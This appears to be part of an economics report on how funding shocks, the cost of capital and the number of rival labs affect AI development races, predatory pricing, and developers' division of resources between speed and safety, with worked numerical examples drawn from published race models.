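AI labs have both up-front and running costs. A non-cancelable contract for computing power resembles the up-front payment in Loury's model, while salaries and contracts that a lab can cancel at short notice are closer to the running costs in Lee and Wilde's. When a leader runs short of money, a follower might therefore place a large order for chips to take advantage, yet feel less pressure to push its existing teams as hard as possible.

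### Why followers give up

Both models also leave out partial progress. No firm gets closer to the discovery until one makes it, so none can fall behind. When firms can be ahead or behind, a small difference between them may decide the race near its start.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race in which progress depends only on effort. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. If a higher cost of capital is treated as a higher discount rate, a rise in the leader's cost of capital could have little visible effect up to a point. A slightly larger rise could change who wins, and the old leader would then have no reason to continue.

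Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that a follower can be driven out of a race even when it could still win by luck. In one of their models, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and the prize is large enough to support one firm but not two. Suppose one firm starts a day before the other. If both keep going, the early firm will be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even with a competitor. From then on it will never quit, so the late firm, which still expects a loss, must. The late firm can foresee this, so it drops out at once.

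This argument holds only if the leader can pay for its research until the race ends. Fudenberg and colleagues do not include finance, but a shock that could force the leader out would remove the follower's reason to quit. News of a leader's financial trouble could therefore bring back a follower that had quit, even if the leader had not yet slowed down.

A follower also keeps trying if it can leapfrog the leader. It can do so when research has several stages and a lucky breakthrough puts it in front, or when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model such delays by letting each firm take one cheap step or two expensive ones per period, without seeing its rival's choice until the period ends. A follower that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes one step per period. If the firms are level and not too far from the end,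 both take two.

If the follower is one step behind, both firms have to vary their effort unpredictably. Suppose the prize is 100, and a firm can walk (take one step) for 5 or sprint (take two) for 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always walked, the follower would sprint, tie for the prize and expect 50 for a cost of 20. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up and the leader's extra spending would be wasted. So the leader sprints 60 percent of the time, just often enough that the follower gains nothing on average by sprinting. If the prize were 50, the leader would need to sprint only 20 percent of the time.

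A larger prize also makes a follower one step behind compete further from the finish, but it has no effect on a follower two steps behind. Good news about AI profits might therefore intensify competition between labs that were already close without bringing back labs that had fallen further behind. Shorter information delays make followers give up sooner, because the leader can respond before anyone overtakes it. As the delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead makes the follower drop out.

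### Close races and catching up

In most later models, followers slow down but stay in the race. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modeled a race in which players advance step by step and progress depends partly on luck. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Economists call the follower's reduced effort the discouragement effect. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a continuous version of the model that allows for unequal players, has equilibria with a similar effect.

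Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, explain most clearly why this happens. Two firms must complete two stages of research, and each can see when the other completes one. Both pay running costs, as in Lee and Wilde's model. Each firm raises its rate of success in the current stage until the marginal cost of raising it further equals the gain from a breakthrough.

For example, if the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10 percent, and working at speed p costs 100p² a year, both firms begin at a speed of 0.17. When one completes the first stage, it speeds up to 0.26, at which it expects to finish in just under four years, and the other slows to 0.12. If the follower then catches up, both work at 0.36. A breakthrough is worth less to the follower than to the leader because it would only bring the follower level. Once they are level, either firm could win the whole prize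 with its next success.

Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works faster than an active follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level. Their result for when one firm first takes the lead is weaker. In their simulations, the follower never responded by speeding up, but they also constructed a case, with only two possible speeds and no discounting, in which the leader speeds up and the follower does so in response.

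#### Temporary and permanent shocks

How long a shock lasts can also determine whether the follower slows down or speeds up. In Grossman and Shapiro's example, both firms have the same costs, but one can extend it by doubling the leader's cost after it has taken the lead. If that cost will return to normal when the follower catches up, the leader slows by about 40 percent and the follower, under less pressure, slows by about 5 percent. If the increase is permanent, the leader slows by a similar amount but the follower speeds up by about 15 percent. Drawing level is now worth 35 to the follower, up from 28, because it would then be competing with a permanently weaker firm.

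A follower that expects a leader's funding trouble to pass within months may reduce its effort, while one that expects it to last will try to catch up. The leader therefore has a reason to persuade its rivals that any trouble will be brief.

A rise in the cost of capital for both firms may not affect them equally either. In the simple contest, it slowed both by the same proportion. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, a high discount rate made the follower more likely to quit, as did a small prize or a large fixed cost of staying in the race. If the follower quits, the leader might go faster or slower than before it took the lead. It has more reason to speed up because it is closer to the prize, which matters more when investors are impatient, but less reason to hurry because it no longer has a rival.

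#### Selling the lead

A leader can also raise money by licensing its results to the follower. In the numerical example, two level firms are worth 56 together and a leader and follower 51, so the leader could share its first-stage results for a fee that left both better off. Both would then increase their speed to 0.36. Grossman and Shapiro found that a high discount rate makes such a deal more attractive, because two laboratories will probably finish sooner than one. Expensive capital could therefore speed up a race by encouraging the leader to let its rival catch up.

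#### Riskier research

Followers can change their methods as well as their effort. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) models a two-stage race in which the leader invests more, but the follower is more likely to choose a riskier line of research that needs the same effort on average. Riskier research has a more variable time to success, and is not necessarily more dangerous to other people. The follower may choose it because a steady project could leave it in second place, whereas an early success could put it ahead. A shock that widened the gap between two labs could therefore make the follower spend less but bet on a more unusual idea.

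#### Laboratory tests

Experiments support the prediction about close races better than the one about discouragement. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired volunteers at random in a series of races and found that average effort was highest when the players were tied. But *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers' 1987 model of the same name, found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and neither player came to dominate as the gap widened.

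Players at a disadvantage may try harder. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues compared contests in which volunteers had unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Unequal abilities produced the most effort overall because the weaker players responded very aggressively. A lab's managers answer to investors and have far more at stake than these volunteers, so they may be more careful with money. Still, a follower's pride or anger could outweigh the discouragement of being behind.

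### Why a rich rival may cause poor results

A rival may be able to change a lab's funding as well as react to it. An old theory of predatory pricing held that a rich firm could sell at a loss until a poorer one ran out of money. Critics replied that investors would fund a good firm through a price war because it would be profitable afterwards, and that the rich firm would know this and not start one.

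Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explained why investors may not rescue a firm that a rival is trying to drive out of the market. Managers know more than investors about a firm's true profits and may waste or hide money. Investors can discipline them by threatening to stop funding the firm if its results are poor, but this threat gives the rival a reason to worsen those results.

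#### The incentive step by step

Chan, Fung and Lu (2013) set out a two-period version of the problem in *Predation Due to Bargaining Power Difference in Financial Contracting*. Say a lab needs 20 from an investor at the start of each of two years. It earns 150 in a good year and 10 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely, so on average it earns four times what it needs. The investor sees only the earnings the lab reports.

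In the final year the lab has nothing to lose by reporting 10 and repaying only that. Nobody would therefore lend it 20 for a single year. Over two years, the investor can promise to fund the second year only if the lab reports a good first one. The lab expects to earn 80 in the second year and repay 10, so continuing is worth 70 to it. After a good first year it will pay up to 80 to continue, whereas if it pretended to have had a bad year it would pay 10 and lose its funding. The investor's expected profit is

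−20 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (80 − 20 + 10) = 20

Now suppose a rival can start a price war at a cost of 6. The price war would take customers from the lab and raise the chance of a bad first year from 50 to 80 percent. The rival would gain 40 if the lab lost its funding and closed. The price war therefore brings the rival an expected 0.3 × 40, or 12, so it is worth starting even though the lab is a good business. It also cuts the investor's expected profit from 20 to 2.

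The investor cannot easily solve this by forgiving bad results caused by a price war. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan point out in *Predatory Pricing* that a lender may be unable to tell the effects of a price war from those of bad management, and that proving the difference in court would be slow and uncertain. A firm that had wasted its money could also blame its rivals.

#### The remedy and its cost

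One remedy is to make funding depend less on results. The investor could promise to fund the second year half the time even after a bad first year. The rival would then gain only 0.3 × 0.5 × 40, or 6, from the price war, which is no more than the war costs. But a lab that had a good year would have less to lose by hiding it, so it would pay only 45 to be sure of continuing, and the investor's expected profit would fall to zero.

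The investor could instead stop funding the lab after a bad year and fund a second year only half the time after a good one. This also makes the price war pointless, because the lab might close anyway, and it leaves the investor with an expected profit of 5. In Chan and colleagues' model, investors choose this "shallow pocket" remedy. However, some successful labs then close, which is what the rival wanted.

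Either remedy works only if the rival knows about the contract and believes the investor will keep to it. If the investor might renegotiate once the price war has begun, the contract deters the rival less. Chan and colleagues credit Christopher Snyder with showing in 1996 that contracts can still prevent predation despite possible renegotiation, but less often.

An investor who ignored the danger of a price war would control managers most tightly but also give rivals the greatest reason to start one. Bolton and colleagues argue that lenders have no fully satisfactory solution. Some will lend less to new firms or charge them more from the start, so the threat of a price war can reduce competition even if one never happens.

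#### Which AI labs are exposed

Bolton and colleagues set five conditions for this kind of predation to be plausible. The target must depend on outside money, and that money must depend on early results. The attack must damage those results enough to threaten the funding. The attacker must understand the target's position and have either its own cash or much easier access to credit.

Several of these conditions hold for stand-alone AI labs. OpenAI needs outside money to cover its losses, and both it and Anthropic have funding deals whose terms depend on milestones or revenue. Rivals can read about these terms in the press or in securities filings. Google and Microsoft could use money from their older businesses to pay for a period of low prices. It is less clear whether low prices could do enough damage to labs that have raised tens of billions of dollars and whose sales are growing quickly.

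Google's stake in Anthropic also weakens its incentive to drive Anthropic out of business with a price war. In the numerical example, if the rival owned shares in the lab and would lose 25 on them when the lab closed, its gain from the closure would fall from 40 to 15. The price war would then cost 6 and bring an expected gain of only 4.5. Investments between competitors can therefore protect a lab from predation.

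In Chan and colleagues' model, a firm doesn't have to be rich to attack a rival. Both firms need outside money and differ only in how well they can bargain with investors. The firm that gets better terms may attack the other because a bad year would hurt it less. A lab that investors are competing to fund could therefore start a price war against one that is struggling to raise money, even if neither makes a profit.

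Bolton and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a cable television company that entered the market in Sacramento, California. It had $6 million and planned to use bank loans to expand from 5,000 homes towards a market of 400,000. The established company cut its prices drastically, and the entrant stopped connecting customers after eight months. The entrant later sued, and the case settled for $12 million.

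Predation changes how a leader is likely to respond to a follower's financial trouble. In the simple contest, a leader reduces its effort when a follower's costs rise. But if the follower's investors have become less patient, it could drop out of the race after one more disappointing quarter, which gives a leader with plenty of cash a reason to compete harder. The leader would probably cut prices or release products sooner, since those actions affect the follower's revenue more quickly than research does.

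Debt makes the response even harder to predict. Povel and Raith (2004) list models in which debt makes a firm compete more aggressively, others in which it makes the firm less aggressive, and one in which either can happen. A follower that has borrowed heavily might therefore respond to a price war by cutting its prices further or by retreating to save cash.

Low prices alone are poor evidence of predation. Bolton and colleagues note that a firm may sell below cost because producing more teaches it to produce more cheaply, or because its product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. An AI company could have either reason. The test for predation is whether the low price would still make sense if every rival were certain to survive.

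## How a change in resources is divided between speed and safety

A developer that loses funding works more slowly, but it also has less to spend on making its systems safe. A funding cut can therefore delay an advanced system while raising its conditional risk, which is the probability of disaster given that someone builds it. Whether the cut makes the developer safer depends partly on how the developer divides it between speed and safety.

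### Two firms with fixed budgets

The following example is illustrative. Two identical firms each split a budget R between speed x and safety z. If its rival's speed is y, a firm wins the race with probability x/(x + y). The winner survives, meaning that its system causes no disaster, with probability z/(1 + z). A firm collects the prize only if it wins and survives, so it chooses the split that maximises

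x/(x + y) × z/(1 + z)

Moving a dollar from safety to speed raises the first factor and lowers the second. At the best split, the two proportional changes are equal:

y/(x(x + y)) = 1/(z(1 + z))

The firms are identical, so y equals x in equilibrium and the condition becomes z(1 + z) = 2x.

With a budget of 5, each firm puts 3 into speed and 2 into safety, and the winner has a 67 percent chance of surviving. If a common shock cuts both budgets to 2, each firm puts 1 into speed and 1 into safety, and the chance of survival falls to 50 percent. The firms cut safety by a smaller proportion than speed because the first unit of safety raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points and the second by only 17. Safety's share of the budget therefore rises from 40 to 50 percent, but the firms are less safe because survival depends on the amount of safety work, not its share.

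If only one firm's budget falls to 2, that firm spends 1.13 of it on speed to keep up with its richer rival, and its chance of surviving a win drops to 47 percent. Facing weaker competition, the rival moves some money from speed to safety, which raises its chance of surviving a win to 71 percent. The richer firm wins about 69 percent of the time, so the overall chance of survival is 63 percent. In this example, a firm-specific shock does less harm than a common one because the firm that kept its money becomes safer.

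### When capability makes safety harder

These results assume that a more capable system is no harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, drop that assumption. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s. If Xₚ is the computing power a developer uses for performance and Xₛ the amount it uses for safety, then

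p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

The constants A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. In one version of the model, the chances of winning and of surviving a win have the same form as in the budget example. In another, every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

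Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that, for two identical developers, a higher price of computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason is that doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's safety level by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is less than α/β, this factor is above 1 and larger projects are safer. If θ is greater than α/β, the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety spending raises it, so larger projects are more dangerous.

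The budget example has α and β equal to 1 and θ equal to 0, so a cut makes winning more dangerous. If θ were 1, the chance of survival would equal safety's share of the budget. Each firm would put two thirds of any budget into safety, so a cut from 5 to 2 would leave the chance of survival at 67 percent. If θ were 2, the same cut would raise the chance of survival slightly, from 78 to 79 percent.

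When a lab borrows to buy chips, a higher cost of capital raises the effective price of its computing power. Whether this makes AI safer depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Researchers have studied in great detail how performance grows with computing power, but Jensen and colleagues found far less work on how safety does. They suggest θ may be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. For a system that could escape its developer's control, greater capability probably makes the safety problem harder, which would imply a higher θ.

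### How the number of rivals changes the answer

In the budget example, a firm gets nothing if its rival wins, whether or not a disaster follows, but a real catastrophe would hurt the losers too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at many different kinds of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

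In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on conditional risk changes sign at a critical market size. Firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below that size and negative above it, yet they race even when it is negative. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety especially when there are fewer players. Market size therefore seems to mean the number of firms, so extra resources would lower conditional risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. Cutting every firm's funding would then delay AGI in either case, but make it more dangerous in a small market and less dangerous in a large one.

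#### A possible reason for the sign change

A simpler model than theirs produces the same pattern. Each of n firms has resources R and puts a share s into speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of sR per year, and if it gets there first, the probability of a disaster is s. Survival therefore depends only on the split, as in the budget example with θ equal to 1. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1, a disaster gives every firm a payoff of −1, and firms discount future payoffs at 10 percent a year.

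A firm that wins today gets 1 with probability 1 − s and loses 1 with probability s, so it expects 1 − 2s. But it gives up its place in the unfinished race, which is worth some amount u. Its best choice of s maximises s × (1 − 2s − u), which gives

s = (1 − u)/4

So the more the unfinished race is worth, the less a firm puts into speed.

Extra resources for everyone bring AGI closer, which raises or lowers u depending on whether a firm expects to gain or lose when someone reaches AGI. Each firm has a 1 in n chance of being the winner but suffers any disaster in full, so its expected payoff is (1 − s)/n − s. With two firms this is positive, so u rises and each firm has more to lose from a reckless win. With five firms it is negative, so u falls and a dangerous win today looks better than waiting for a rival to cause the disaster.

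Raising each firm's resources from 0.1 to 1 reduces conditional risk from 24 to 21 percent with two firms, leaves it at 25 percent with three, and raises it from 27 to 28 percent with five. In this example, even a tenfold change in resources therefore matters much less than the number of firms. The size of the effect could be quite different under other assumptions.

The model also shows why firms would stay in a race that they expect to leave them worse off. With five firms and resources of 1 each, a firm expects to lose 0.13. If it stopped while the other four continued, it would expect to lose 0.26, because it could still suffer a disaster but could no longer win. If all five stopped, none would lose anything. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the Harris School's account. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China. Since a catastrophe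 would hit both, the harm from it cancels out when either country compares racing with waiting.

### When firms fail or merge

A shock can also change the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation, in which more firms share a fixed pool of resources, increases both total speed and conditional risk, because it moves resources from safety to speed. A merger has the opposite effect.

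A bankruptcy also reduces the number of firms, but it may destroy resources as well. The table uses the simple model above to separate these changes. It starts with five firms that have resources of 0.2 each.

| Event | Firms | Total resources | Conditional risk | Expected wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.0 | 27.3% | 3.7 years |
| All five lose 60% of their resources | 5 | 0.4 | 26.5% | 9.4 years |
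| Three fail and their resources are lost | 2 | 0.4 | 23.2% | 10.8 years |
| The five merge into two | 2 | 1.0 | 22.1% | 4.5 years |

The common cut and the three failures remove the same amount of money and both cause a long delay, but the failures reduce conditional risk more because they leave fewer rivals. The merger reduces it most, though AGI arrives much sooner than after the failures. The effect of a lab's failure therefore depends on what happens to its chips and staff. If the survivors acquire them cheaply, the result is closer to the merger. If the chips are obsolete by the time a court releases them, the result is closer to the three failures.

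A boom can instead raise risk by funding new entrants. If they push the industry past the critical size, the extra money also begins to raise conditional risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

The firms in the table are identical, but in practice those with cash, patient shareholders or government help are more likely to survive a bust, and they may not be the most careful. If the labs that spent most on safety failed, conditional risk could rise even with fewer rivals.

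Other models give only partly similar results about fragmentation. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, provided that extra labs do not add to the industry's total hazard at a given level of research. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

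An earlier paper by Polborn alone, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It models players who choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it crosses an unknown threshold. The danger arises because there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. These players do not divide a budget between speed and safety, so the model leaves out the shift of resources that produces the result on fragmentation. It does show that the result depends on how a disaster comes about as well as on the number of competitors.

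### How a funding gap affects safety

Many of these models build on one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In that model, safety directly slows a developer down, and there is no budget to divide between speed and safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets the model out in full.

Each developer has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's probability of avoiding disaster equals its safety level, so a winner with s = 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

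The model also has an enmity parameter, e, which measures how bad a rival's win is for a developer, on a scale where a disaster is 1. If e is 0.5, losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster. A winner with safety level s expects a payoff of s, and each loser expects (1 − e) × s.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking would give the follower a payoff of about s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e) × s. The follower is content to lose as long as

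s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, capped at 1. It is more careful when its lead is larger and less careful when enmity is greater.

#### Shocks to the leader, the follower and both

A firm-specific shock changes Δ, the leader's lead in capability. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader loses funding worth 0.1 of capability, its lead halves and the risk rises to 80 percent. If the follower suffers the same loss, the lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 40 percent. A shock to the leader is most dangerous when it makes the race even, because neither side then chooses any safety and disaster is certain. If the leader lost 0.5, the follower would move ahead by 0.3 and the risk would again be 40 percent.

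A shock that hits both developers changes the leader's safety level only if it changes the gap between their capabilities. If both lose the same amount of capability, the gap stays the same. If both lose the same percentage, the gap shrinks by that percentage. For example, if capabilities of 1 and 0.8 both fall by a fifth, the lead drops from 0.2 to 0.16 and the risk rises from 60 to 68 percent. A poorer industry is then more dangerous, as in the budget example, but here the reason is that a smaller lead gives the leader less room to be careful.

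Because the highest score always wins in this model, the follower never wins, and its carelessness never causes a disaster. This may make the follower's financial trouble look better for safety than it is. In the budget example, where luck plays a part, the poorer firm won about three races in ten, and those wins were the most dangerous.

Owning a stake in a rival can discourage a price war, and it can also reduce enmity. Suppose a leader that is short of cash sells shares to the follower. If this cuts the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Bova and colleagues study a related arrangement in which developers promise to donate much of any enormous profit to good causes. Winning then matters less, and the risk of disaster falls.

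#### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared developers that know nobody's capability, developers that know only their own, and developers that know everyone's. More knowledge can increase the risk. Suppose that chance determines each of n developers' capabilities, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The average gap between the top two is then μ/(n + 1). If they know everyone's capability, and μ is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster is

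1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

If no developer knows its own capability or anyone else's, the risk is 1 − μ/(en). For two developers, with μ of 0.6 and e of 1, the risk is 70 percent without this knowledge and 80 percent with it. Developers without this knowledge all choose the same moderate safety level. Once they know their positions, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut its safety sharply.

News of a funding round or a securities filing may therefore affect safety even if it changes nobody's resources, but whether it improves or reduces safety is disputed. According to Jensen and colleagues, later research by Emery-Xu and others found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly competitive race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. A developer that overestimates its rival may also hurry unnecessarily, and accurate news would correct that mistake.

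Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that developers choose only once in both this model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Neither model therefore covers when a developer should pause or release a system.

### Subsidies and windfalls for one developer

If a bigger lead makes the leader safer, a government might want to subsidise one developer. Jensen and colleagues tested this by lowering one developer's price of computing power while keeping its rival's the same. With a large enough subsidy, they could make the chance of disaster as small as they liked. The rival could no longer compete, so the subsidised developer could win easily and spend its cheap computing power on safety.

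Unless θ was low, the first reductions in the price of computing power increased the risk of disaster, because the developer used the cheaper computing power to improve performance faster than safety. Too small a subsidy could therefore make the race more dangerous.

Which developer to subsidise depends on how strongly safety and performance conflict. When the conflict is strong, subsidising the less productive developer narrows the gap between the two, and both cut corners on safety to get ahead, so it is usually better to subsidise the more productive one. When the conflict is weak, both can stay safe even if the gap is small, and subsidising the less productive one can be the better choice.

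The model also covers developers that disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety takes a lot of computing power. Subsidising a developer usually lowers the risk if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often raises the risk if it is only slightly more so. In the second case, its extra care doesn't make up for the closer competition or faster development that the subsidy causes.

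A private windfall resembles a subsidy if it lets a lab buy computing power it could not otherwise afford. Anthropic's extra $17 billion in November 2026 was far too little to put Google or OpenAI out of the race. In the model, a windfall of that relative size could raise or lower the risk. Anthropic would have to be considerably more careful than its rivals before one could expect the extra money to make the race safer.

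### When customers pay for safety

In all these models, safety slows a developer down or costs it money, and does nothing to attract customers. But a company that uses an AI system to deal with the public may pay more for a safe one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. One example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots, where an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

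The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each company over the access fee, and the companies can later pay for further training themselves. Accidents become rarer as safety data grows. In the basic version, the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no damage to its reputation. It still has a reason to invest because a safer model saves its customers money, and it can recover part of that saving through higher fees.

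Competition among the provider's customers increases their safety spending. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each company invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its work benefits every customer but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

#### What happens when demand falls

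This mechanism weakens when the number of consumers falls. With fewer bookings, a travel agency has fewer accidents to prevent, but a given amount of safety data costs as much as before. While the companies are still paying for some training of their own, the total amount of safety data is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where β measures how fast accidents fall as data grows, b measures how costly a lack of data is, and λ is the price of data. A measures how much a company's profit depends on its costs, and is proportional to the number of consumers. If β is 1, losing half the consumers reduces the total by 29 percent.

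When demand falls, the customers cut their spending first. Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider keeps its investment unchanged while its customers are still investing, because what it can charge depends on how much training it saves them. Once they have stopped investing, any further fall in demand reduces the provider's investment too. A lab's safety budget could therefore look stable early in a slump while the systems people use were already becoming less safe.

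The effect of a slump on safety spending also depends on its cause. Safety spending falls if consumers leave because they have less money. But if they leave because of a well-publicised accident, those who remain may punish the next accident more severely. That would raise b, and the resulting increase in safety investment could outweigh the decrease from losing consumers.

In this model, a funding shock that doesn't change demand has no direct effect, because no one's budget is limited. A lab short of cash could still benefit from customers who pay for safety, so it would have a reason to protect the work they value while cutting the rest. Tsoy covers problems that customers can notice, such as toxic language and bad advice, but excludes catastrophic risks, which customers have much less reason to pay to prevent.

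#### Using idle chips for safety

If a fall in demand leaves a lab with idle chips, moving them to safety research would cost it little revenue. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers gets more expensive as they are left with less, which suggests it would be cheapest when they have more than they need.

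Gan's scenario covers an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if labs develop at full speed, a figure that comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise receive over the period, and the freed computing power goes to safety research early, the chance falls to 51 percent. Early research helps more because its findings protect every later system.

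In Gan's model a regulator makes this choice. A lab with idle chips might prefer to use them for capability research, which could help it overtake a rival and win back customers. Even a rule on safety spending would not remove that incentive. In Gan's racing model, which uses the same scenario, requiring every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. A common limit on the share that goes to capability research lowers that chance to 4 percent.

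## How the cost of capital and the size of the prize affect the decision to slow down

Real labs can slow down for a while and speed up again if their rivals don't follow, an option missing from models in which developers choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh studied this option in September 2026. Their model has no lenders or investors, so treating a funding shock as a change in its parameters is an interpretation.

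### Racing and pacing around a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. Suppose a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above this threshold. Its hazard (the rate at which it occurs, given that it has not happened yet) may rise as that firm's capability moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

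A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β and development itself costs nothing, both firms gain when they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a follower races until it catches up, while the leader stops and waits, sometimes after racing a little further ahead. Once they are level at the threshold, both advance at rate g, the same rate as safety. If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race.

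Suppose the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, and firms discount profits at rate r. For two level firms at the threshold, racing forever makes each dollar of current annual profit worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing forever makes it worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing therefore pays at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the profit growth it gives up. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5) and profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race (α − β = 0.10), pacing is worthwhile once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year. If profit growth halves to 5 percent, that threshold falls to 2.5 percent.

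The discount rate does not affect whether racing or pacing is worth more, because it enters both values in the same way. At a hazard of 5 percent, racing and pacing are each worth 10 times current profit if the discount rate is 15 percent, and 6.7 times if it is 20 percent.

### Three equilibrium regions

Each firm also considers what it could gain by acting alone. Below the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile, either firm would do better by racing, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. This cutoff uses α alone because a leader that slows by itself gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

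With α at 0.16 and β at 0.06, the cutoffs are 5 and 8 percent. At a hazard of 6 percent, both firms would prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. A firm that did so would lose its lead and be safe only until its rival caught up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, it earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing at once.

Firms can sustain pacing in this middle region by threatening to race forever if either breaks the arrangement. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium. A shock that convinced one firm that the other was about to race could therefore end pacing, even if it didn't change either firm's costs or profits.

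Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 6.4 percent. If a funding cut slowed safety research and lowered g to 0.4, the cutoffs would rise to 6 and 9.6 percent. Firms pacing at a hazard of 5.5 percent would then go back to racing, even though the cut did not affect their budgets for capability research.

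### Reading a shock into the model

If profits fall by the same proportion at every level of capability, the choice between racing and pacing does not change. A recession that halved all profits, for example, would halve both the gain from racing and the loss from a disaster, so the cutoffs would stay the same. The choice depends on how quickly profit grows as systems improve. News that customers will not pay much more for better models lowers α, and probably β too. If both halve, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 8 percent to 2.5 and 4 percent. At a hazard of 3 percent, firms that previously could only race could now either race or pace. At 4.5 percent, mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

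A shock that makes customers quicker to switch suppliers raises β instead. If β rose from 0.06 to 0.11, the lower cutoff would fall to 2.5 percent, but the upper one would stay at 8 percent. Pacing would become possible at more levels of danger, while racing would be as hard to rule out as before.

A higher cost of capital, treated as a higher discount rate, changes neither cutoff if the hazard is constant. The discount rate matters when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because racing then brings extra profit soon and most of the danger later. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1.6 percentage points for each unit of capability above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. When the discount rate rises from 15 to 20 percent, the effective hazard falls from about 5.6 to about 4.5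 percent, and firms that could sustain pacing race instead.

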